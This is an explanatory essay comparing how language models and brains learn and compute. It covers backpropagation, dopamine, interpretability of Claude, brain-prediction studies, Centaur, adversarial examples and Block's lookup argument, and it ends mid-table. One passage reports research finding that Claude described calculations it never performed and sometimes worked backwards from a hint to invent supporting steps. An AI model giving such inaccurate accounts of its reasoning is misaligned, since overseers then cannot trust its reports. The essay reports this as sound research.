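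BabyLM has so far produced little evidence that sight closes the gap. In 2024, no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' own models, and the only such entry in 2025 did not either. But the teams had to use images that another network had converted into numbers, and the organisers suspect that this held the models back. In another track, models could get feedback from a larger "teacher" model, somewhat as children do from adults. Charpentier and colleagues found that this was not yet as effective as simply predicting text.

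### Backpropagation and the brain

Training adjusts each weight according to how changing it would affect the loss. A program could measure these effects by nudging the weights one at a time, but a model with billions of weights would need billions of trial runs for every training step. *Backpropagation* calculates all these effects in one backward pass through the network.

In a simple example, a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* to get a middle value, then multiplies that value by a weight *b* to get its output. The input is 2, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3. The correct output is 5, and the loss is half the square of the error.

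1. The program runs the network forwards and stores the results. The middle value is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the output is 1 × 3 = 3.
2. It calculates the error at the output, 3 − 5 = −2.
3. For *b*, it multiplies the error by the middle value: −2 × 1 = −2.
4. It sends the error back through *b*, which gives −2 × 3 = −6. For *a*, it multiplies this by the input: −6 × 2 = −12.
5. It multiplies both results by the step size, say 0.01, and subtracts them from the weights, so *b* becomes 3.02 and *a* becomes 0.62.

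The output is now about 3.74, which is closer to 5. In a deep network, the program repeats step 4 for each layer in turn.

Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was among the first to argue that the brain could not work like this. To correct *a*, the program needs the value of *b*. Nerve fibres carry signals mainly in one direction, and there is no obvious way for information about the strength of later connections between neurons (synapses) to reach earlier ones. The brain would need a return path with matching strengths. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists this need for matching strengths among the main objections, along with the need for global coordination and long-range communication. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that a network must finish its forward pass, storing all its intermediate values, before it can learn anything. To learn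 from a sequence of events, it must also store its state at every moment.

Proposed alternatives try to use only information available at the synapse. The classic local rule, Hebbian learning, strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, whether or not the result was good. Three-factor rules, which *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) discusses, add a signal that reaches many synapses at once and indicates success or failure. A recently active synapse keeps a temporary trace, so a later reward can still strengthen it.

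Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can also learn when the error travels back through fixed random weights. In the example above, replacing the 3 in step 4 with a random number such as 1 would change the result for *a* from −12 to −4, which still moves *a* in the right direction. A negative number would at first move it the wrong way, but during training the forward weights tend to align with the random ones. In *equilibrium propagation*, the network first settles on an answer. Training then nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each connection changes according to how the activity of the neurons at its ends changed between the two settled states, so the network needs no separate calculation for the errors. The original version still assumes that connections are equally strong in both directions.

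None of these methods yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and suitability for existing hardware, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*. Neuroscientists don't know which rule the brain follows. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) suggests that feedback connections and chemical signals such as dopamine could together identify the synapses that need to change. So the brain almost certainly doesn't carry out the five steps above, but it may make similar corrections in another way, and the continuum view requires only that the corrections be similar.

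### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

For learning from rewards, brains and machines have more in common. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed *temporal-difference learning*, which updates a prediction as soon as a better one is available instead of waiting for the final result. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward will follow each situation. After each step it calculates an error:

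δ = *r* + γ*V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

Here *r* is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. A positive δ means things are going better than expected, so the learner raises its estimate for the old situation.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. For simplicity, let γ be 1. At first the learner has not connected the light with juice, so the light's *V* is 0 and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the light's *V* is 1. The juice now produces no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, but the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because it is unexpected and predicts juice. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

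In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved this way. The neurons fired when the animals received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. When the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

Of the four comparisons, this one gives the best evidence for the continuum view, but it has limits. Sutton and Barto had drawn on psychologists' experiments with animals, so the match is less of a coincidence than it may look. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine release in mice fitted another rule better, one in which the animal looks back from a reward to its probable cause. Dopamine also signals only how well things are going, not how each synapse should change. And pretraining, in which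 a language model acquires most of its knowledge, involves no rewards. The likeness is closer in the reinforcement learning that follows. There, developers often compare the reward for one answer with the average for several answers to the same question, so the model also learns from the difference between a reward and an expectation.

### Learning during use

A child who touches a hot stove learns from it at once, and remembers. A deployed language model can learn within a conversation, but the effect is temporary. Suppose a user explains that in an invented language "mip" means water, "tosa mip" means cold water and "lun" means milk. Asked for "cold milk", a good model will answer "tosa lun", although none of its weights has changed. The explanation is part of the *context window*, the text the model can process at one time, and the network uses all of that text to calculate its next word.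 In a new conversation without the explanation, the model retains nothing of the language.

This quick learning depends on the slow kind. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models on some tasks by stating each task in the context, without extra training, but concluded that the models had seen too little text to learn robustly from context. They cite earlier work on *induction heads*, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. These develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Children learn new games and words on the spot after hearing far less language. Supporters of the continuum view can reply that children also owe this ability to a slow process, evolution, but that doesn't explain how children manage with so few words.

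*Continual learning* would let a model keep what it learns after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material can erase old knowledge. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then taught it to add two, and it soon lost the ability to add one. Forgetting happens because the same weights serve many purposes, so a change that reduces the loss on new examples may increase it on old ones no longer used in training.

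People forget too, but learning Spanish doesn't wipe out their French. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the rest of the brain, which absorbs them slowly alongside older memories. Engineers do something similar when they mix old examples into new training data. They can also restrict which weights may change. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and tested it on old ones. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary retraining, but by 11 per cent when they changed the few memory entries most specific to the new facts.

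Despite such results, most models in use in 2026 still have fixed weights. Developers release retrained versions, and between releases an agent can carry facts and instructions from one session to the next by writing notes to a file, which the surrounding program later puts back into the context. The model has to read these notes again each time. Fixed weights also have a practical advantage for developers, because people use the same model that the developers tested.

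Unlike people, computer programs can copy what they have learned directly to one another. Whittle and Salvado (2023) quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who imagines 10,000 networks that have different experiences and can instantly share what they learn. A single model with fixed weights may learn less from a day's work than a person does, but one round of retraining can pass on the lessons of millions of conversations to every copy.

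### Where goals come from

From birth, hunger, pain and the need for company influence what children learn. Children also seek out things to learn about. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland describes them crawling towards new toys and pointing at whatever interests them. In pretraining, a language model learns from text its developers have chosen and can't seek out anything else.

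*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) treats this as a difference in kind. It argues that human judgement depends on emotions and goals rooted in evolved concerns such as self-preservation, while a model only minimises its prediction error and "does not care about truth, utility, moral implications, outcomes, or death". According to the paper, training with human feedback adjusts a model's statistical tendencies without giving it goals of its own. The paper describes a model that refused to allow the harassment of a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing her for the same purpose. The training had apparently taught the model to react to certain topics, but not the sense of proportion that would make a person's answers consistent.

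The example is telling, but the general argument would also imply that people don't care about anything, since someone could describe a human brain as ions passing through membranes without mentioning caring. Natural selection had no goals, yet it produced animals that do. Similarly, reinforcement learning can produce a program that steers reliably towards checkmate, even if nobody programmed it with a strategy. Whether a language model has goals depends on what its training has produced, and a description of the training procedure isn't enough to determine that.

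People and models still differ in how their goals arise and what those goals are about. A language model has no body to keep alive and no caregivers to depend on. But people who fear death and want approval wrote most of its training text, and the model has to capture those motives to predict what they write next. Humanlike aims can therefore appear in its output through imitation, without the needs that produce them in people. Developers then reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others.

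### What belongs to machine learning and what to current practice

Engineers can choose whether to fix a model's weights after training. Many machine learning systems that recommend videos or select advertisements continually update their weights based on what users click. Training mainly on text is also a choice, since engineers can train a robot on what its own cameras and sensors record, and can reward it for exploring. In principle, networks can also learn by local rules instead of backpropagation, although nobody has made these rules work as well at a large scale.

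It is unclear whether models need so much data only because of how they are currently built and trained. BabyLM suggests that models can learn much of grammar without trillions of words, but no one has built a model that, from only as much language as a child encounters, acquires general knowledge and the ability to learn quickly. Human learning proves that some process can do this, but that process may not resemble present neural networks, and it may depend on a body and an evolutionary history.

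Human and machine learning also differ in two more fundamental ways. A learned system on an ordinary digital computer consists of numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly, so machines can share what they have learned by direct copying, which people can't do. Someone also has to set the criterion by which a machine learning system improves, such as predicting text, winning a game or satisfying a simulated hunger. Parents and teachers influence what a child comes to want, but the child already wants things when they start, and they didn't design the reward system in its brain.

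## What happens inside brains and models

Very different histories can produce much the same mechanism. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, but both use a lens to focus an image on a light-sensitive layer. Brains and language models might likewise work in similar ways even though they learn differently. To find out, researchers have to examine both the answers and the steps that lead to them.

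### How a Claude model adds two numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. A network contains layers of *neurons*, simple units that each calculate one number from the numbers before them. Single neurons seemed hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for them made of 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They then suppressed or added features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

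When the model adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel:

1. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The rough estimate of 92 and the last digit of 5 together give 95, without the model ever carrying a 1. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by up to four without changing the answer. Here it is off by three, and 95 is still the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

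The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently because the first volume would have appeared in 1959 or 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums.

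When asked how it got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the researchers found the same parallel processes as before and no sign of this schoolbook method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but separately learned to do sums through training that favoured correct answers.

People also misreport how they reach decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly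 handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most failed to notice and explained why they had "chosen" it, sometimes mentioning earrings that only the rejected woman wore.

Even Claude's method of addition is less alien than it looks. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer reliably do exact sums, even 2 + 2, but could still tell that 9 was far too large an answer. The human brain can evidently estimate without calculating exactly. The case doesn't show whether healthy people combine the two processes as Claude does.

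People usually report more accurately on steps they carry out consciously. Someone who adds on paper can say which digit she carried. The closest equivalent in a language model is the working it writes out before it answers, but this can mislead as well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same research, compares two cases. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the written ones. When it gave the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

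The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those, the diagrams cover a small part of what the model computes. The addition example is good evidence that a model can use an unfamiliar procedure and describe a different one, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Single neurons

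Two studies from late 2026 suggest that researchers gave up too early on interpreting individual neurons. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activity separately. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed in small steps from one thing to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

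*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in texts about the Gospel of John, so its uses seem unrelated if one looks only at when it is active. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

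Understanding individual neurons isn't enough to understand a whole model, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay switched on for a model's predictions to remain almost unchanged. The number per word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to about 286,000 in the largest. Neuroscientists face a similar problem. They have known since 2005 that some human neurons respond to one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, in many different photographs, but they still can't fully explain how the brain recognises anyone.

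These findings weaken Mitchell's remark that nobody has quite worked out how to study the insides of models. They don't show that the insides are humanlike, because people can also name the parts of a car engine.

### Predicting brain activity

Other researchers compare models with brains directly. Volunteers read or listen to a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and a language model processes the same text. The researchers then predict each brain response as a weighted sum of the numbers the model computed from the text. They fit the weights on part of the recordings and test the predictions on the rest.

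In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used 43 models to predict brain activity in three sets of recordings. In one set, the language model GPT2-XL explained all the variation that was not noise. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that human comprehension relies on prediction too.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, found a flaw in the test. Schrimpf and colleagues had picked the test sentences at random, so the formula had often already been fitted to neighbouring sentences from the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, which makes neighbouring recordings similar whatever the sentences mean. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained only information about which sentences were close together, and no language. When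 the test sentences were picked at random, this model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

The researchers then tested the models on whole passages they had held back. The score of the model without language fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero. Even so, simple features accounted for more than 80 per cent of what GPT2-XL could explain in each set of recordings. For two sets, these features were only the position of a word or sentence in the text and the rate at which words appeared. For the third, the researchers also needed a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning regardless of context. Among models that take context into account, those better at predicting the next word were no longer better at predicting brain activity.

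Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the three sets of recordings, which came from only ten, five and five people. Many other studies avoid the flaw, and those with longer, more natural stories often find that better language models predict brains better. Some newer evidence concerns timing as well as a single score. A network processes each word in one layer after another, and the brain's response to a word unfolds over a fraction of a second. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of the layers matches the timing of the brain responses more closely in larger models, and in models that receive up to 1,000 words of context. The predictability of the words does not explain the match.

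*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that models trained in the same way on material other than language predicted brain activity much worse. But the correlation vanished when the researchers removed information about the position of words. That result is ambiguous because readers need word order to understand a sentence, but position is also one of the simple facts that Hadidi and colleagues warn about. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predict brain activity across several languages, but that two popular explanations, one of them the predictability of words, could not account for which layers predict it best.

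But language models predict some brain responses badly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined two sets of recordings from people following stories and used a language model to suggest what the badly predicted responses had in common. Two themes stood out: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about physical things. Extra training on these subjects brought GPT2-XL closer to the brain recordings, which suggests that the mismatch was not a fixed limit of the model's design.

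Even if a language model's activity perfectly predicted brain activity, the two could still work by different mechanisms. A music box and a pianist playing the same tune produce the same notes at the same moments, so one could predict either from the other, even though the music box uses a rotating cylinder and the pianist uses fingers. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that a successful prediction shows that a simple formula can extract the relevant information from the model, but not which components carry it.

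Experiments that change something inside the model are more informative. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same texts. Their performance on tests of grammar and meaning dropped. The paper concludes that likeness to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. The result may show only that brains and models both need information about grammar and meaning, and that the training damaged this information in the models. Brains and models could still use the information in different ways.

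Andrea de Varda and colleagues found in 2025 that models write more reasoning for problems that take people longer to solve, another supposed likeness between the two. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this likeness in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* by making one such model write more reasoning, less, or none at all before answering. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. It also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. The model may simply have learned from its training examples that hard problems come with long solutions.

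### Whether networks converge

If brains and models share information, it may be because both have to deal with the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce, become more alike as the networks grow larger and better, even if they differ in design or in what they process. Under this *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the networks converge on a representation of reality's underlying statistical structure. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains and infers that, if brains share this representation, larger models and models trained on both text and images should resemble brains more closely.

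Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with captioned photographs. Given a photograph of a lemon, for example, they would find the other photographs that an image network responds to most similarly. They would then do the same for the lemon's caption, using a language model and the other captions. The networks agree if the closest matches are the same in both cases, such as limes and oranges. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

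Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks for purely statistical reasons. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the data so that the items no longer corresponded, recalculating the score each time, and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

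This likeness between systems that have learned from quite different material is real but limited. The photographs and captions also come from people, who decide what to photograph and which things to mention together, so the networks may be converging partly on human habits. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar structures need not represent the same thing. For example, the distances between four towns might happen to match the price differences between four cars.

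### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate human behaviour directly. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memory and planning. The researchers left the original weights unchanged, trained a small set of additional ones, and called the resulting model Centaur.

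In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than specialised psychological models did. Its average loss, again −ln *p*, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. This means it typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent, while the specialised models gave it about 57 per cent. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story behind a task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a gambling game. It predicted people much better than it predicted artificial players. The extra training also brought its internal activity closer to brain recordings.

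However, Centaur predicts each choice after seeing everything the person has done so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a very bad model of human behaviour could pass this test. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines, and the better one becomes the worse one after 50 turns. The rule "people repeat their last choice" is right on nearly every turn, but a program that played by this rule would never switch machines.

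When Centaur played this game itself, it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted choices less well but played more naturally. Both models' play was compared with a simple learning formula, not with human players. Namazova and colleagues did have human data for another gambling game, in which people explored more when they had more turns left. Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike scores and exploration in the same game, so whether Centaur appears humanlike depends partly on which statistic one checks.

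In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to choose the letter J every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur mostly continued to predict what people had done under the original instructions, and it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two tasks it beat them even when given only the series of past choices. Centaur did better with the correct instructions, but it clearly relied a lot on patterns in the choices. Vankov and colleagues cite another test, in which Centaur repeated 256 digits without a mistake, while people usually manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues from such cases that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition.

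A program can also predict people well without resembling a language model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that short, readable programs matched or beat Centaur. Another system had generated these programs as theories of behaviour.

The best recent result in Centaur's favour comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). AI agents invented theories of how people choose between two products, using choices simulated by Centaur instead of human volunteers. In each of 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments, discarded the theory that did worse and wrote a new one. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one was typically off by about 14 percentage points in predicting the share of people who would choose a product. A classic theory, that people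 decide by the most reliable feature on which the products differ, was off by about 33. Theories that the agents had developed with human volunteers did only slightly better than the Centaur-based one, at about 13.

Centaur must therefore capture some real regularities in human choice. Jagadish and colleagues explain that it only has to be right about the differences between rival theories, and that their task avoided its known weaknesses because no choice depended on earlier ones. On the question of mechanism, Centaur is a useful imitation of human behaviour, but it breaks down when conditions change in ways that would matter to a person.

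### Errors that people don't make

Some mistakes reveal differences between models and people that are not visible when both answer correctly. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave an image network a photograph of a panda, which it classified correctly. They then changed each pixel so slightly that the picture looked the same to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such a picture is called an *adversarial example*.

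To make an adversarial example, an attacker changes the picture to increase the network's loss, leaving the network's weights as they are. This works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is the sum of 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 1 and lowers every other pixel by 1, the score goes up by 1,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 3.

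Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks make mistakes like the one about the panda because they learn faint patterns that people can't see. They argued that these patterns really do help to tell one kind of thing from another, and that adversarial changes alter them. To test this, the researchers altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, and labelled each one with the network's mistake. A picture that looked like a dog to any person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. It classified 63 per cent correctly, where guessing would have given 10 per cent. It could only have learned to do this from patterns that people don't notice.

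The experiment doesn't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network without containing any pattern useful to another one, so at least some of these errors are defects. Adversarial changes can also influence people. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues at Google showed volunteers two slightly altered copies of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The volunteers were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

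Human vision therefore seems to respond to some of the same faint patterns, but it gives them much less weight than networks do. Changes that slightly shift a person's guess can reverse a network's answer. This fits the continuum view, which treats the difference as one of degree, but a difference this large matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a network to recognise a stop sign.

### The seven fault lines

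Quattrociocchi and his colleagues offer the most systematic list of differences. They divide human judgement into seven stages and claim that at each stage a "fault line" separates people from language models.

| Fault line | People | Language models, according to the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Start from what they perceive, in the company of others | Start from text |
| Parsing | Perceive a situation, with objects and intentions | Cut text into fragments |
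| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of things and people | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Follow emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what would otherwise have happened | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot tell what they don't know, and must always answer |
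| Value | Judge in the light of morals and real consequences | Produce probable text with nothing at stake |

The parsing entry mostly describes how engineers build the systems, and few people would dispute it. According to the entries on causality and metacognition, certain abilities are missing, which researchers can test with experiments.

In support of the claim about causality, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. Other experiments provide evidence against the claim. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal activity encoded the position of the pieces. When they changed this encoding to represent a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in the new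 position. It had kept track of the state of the board, not just learned which moves tend to follow which. Othello is much simpler than the real world, however.

Lindsey and colleagues found something comparable in a medical case. Claude read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about problems with her sight. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the text never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a different illness. So the model inferred the illness and used it to choose the next question. This alone doesn't prove that the model represents the illness as a *cause* of the symptoms, since a strong association between the two could produce the same result.

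In 2025 Hanna Dettki and colleagues directly compared people with four language models on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, as when either rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, often gave nonsensical answers. Answers from GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude were often closer to the correct probabilities than people's were, partly because people tended to assume that the causes occur together. Even these models did not fully capture some subtler patterns, such as the fact that rain makes a wet lawn weaker evidence that the sprinkler was on. The claim that models rely on correlations where people use causal models is therefore too simple, since in this experiment the people were more inclined to rely on association.

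The claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" holds up less well. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, expecting it not to know the name. In its raw form, which just continues a text, Claude answered pickleball. As an assistant, it said it couldn't find such a person. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes pretraining from the deployed system. That distinction matters here because the claim that a model must always guess describes the raw form quite well, but further training had taught the assistant to decline.

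According to Anthropic's account, this refusal comes from features that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model responded that Batkin plays chess. The same mistake sometimes happens without this intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. People make a similar mistake when a face seems familiar and they wrongly think they know whose it is.

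So the model has some access to whether it knows something, even though its account of the sum 36 + 59 shows very little access to how it works things out. In October 2025 an Anthropic study in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* tested whether models can report on their own internal activity. The researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Imitating what people write about introspection wouldn't help a model name a newly inserted pattern, so some of these reports must depend on the internal state itself. But a 20 per cent success rate is a poor reason to trust what a model says about its own reasoning.

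## Whether a different mechanism is a reason to withhold the word

The evidence about brains and models is mixed, but suppose that the difference view is right about mechanism. Someone who concludes that learned systems aren't intelligent then reasons roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is a certain kind of process.
2. Learned systems don't have that process.
3. So learned systems aren't intelligent.

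An argument of the same form would prove that aeroplanes don't fly, since birds fly by flapping their wings and aeroplanes don't flap. The mistake is to treat flapping, which is one way of flying, as part of what flying means. To show that learned systems aren't intelligent, the argument needs a stronger first premise, namely that nothing counts as intelligent unless it has the process that people have.

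Some words do depend on mechanism. A letter from a printer isn't handwritten, even if nobody can see the difference, because "handwritten" describes how someone produced it. "Fly" describes an achievement, so it applies to anything that travels through the air under its own power. *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* (Holm and Banerjee, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that whether a computer can think was no more interesting a question than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and nobody learns anything about submarines from this. Whether a different mechanism is a reason to withhold the word "intelligence" depends on whether it is more like "handwritten" or more like "fly".

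Whether the second premise is true depends on how specifically one describes the process. No computer has it if it is electrochemical signalling between living cells, but learned systems plainly do if it is correcting predictions in response to errors. A critic needs a description narrow enough to exclude machines but which still helps explain why the process matters.

### Block's lookup machine

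Ned Block gave the best-known argument that intelligence depends at least partly on how a system produces its behavior. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) considers a definition in the same spirit, that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. Block argues that a machine could have this capacity without having any intelligence.

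Suppose that the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. A huge team of programmers writes down all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
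3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

It carries on like this until the hour is up. All its replies make sense, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition, which has to hold in imaginary cases too.

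His other example is closer to everyday life. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones got the trick from a comic book. Once people find out, they stop thinking he is a genius, although his moves are as good as before. So whether people ordinarily call someone intelligent does depend on process, at least when the performance merely reproduces somebody else's intelligence.

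Block's argument gives surprisingly little support to the three-step argument. He also imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some processes rule intelligence out, not that intelligence requires any particular one. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which he suspects has to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more. He adds that if engineers ever gave a machine general methods of learning, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

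By this standard, a language model's mechanism counts against calling it intelligent only to the extent that the model echoes answers it has memorised. It can't be mostly a table of stored answers. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 could hold fewer than a trillion twenty-word sentences, and on Block's figure there are over a thousand times as many meaningful ones, even before counting the ways to combine them into conversations. The model must work out most of its replies, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. But a model may well have memorised the answer to a famous riddle or an old exam question. Its success is then as misleading as Jones's, so one has to check for echoing case by case.

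The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought that even the table might count as intelligent. Suppose researchers one day write a program that reproduces a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results, and software could do this automatically until only a table remained. No human being would have invented the replies. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) argues that the table would just be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who thinks the original intelligent can't dismiss the table out of hand. Block could answer that the thinking took place while the software was filling the table, and that the table only replays it. Neither of them would reject the table merely because it doesn't work like a brain.

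### Acting like us and working like us

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) draws a distinction that helps to sort these positions. An intelligence is *outwardly familiar* if it acts as people do in tasks that take intelligence, and *inwardly familiar* if it does so by the same mechanisms. Both are matters of degree.

| | Works like us | Works differently |
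| --- | --- | --- |
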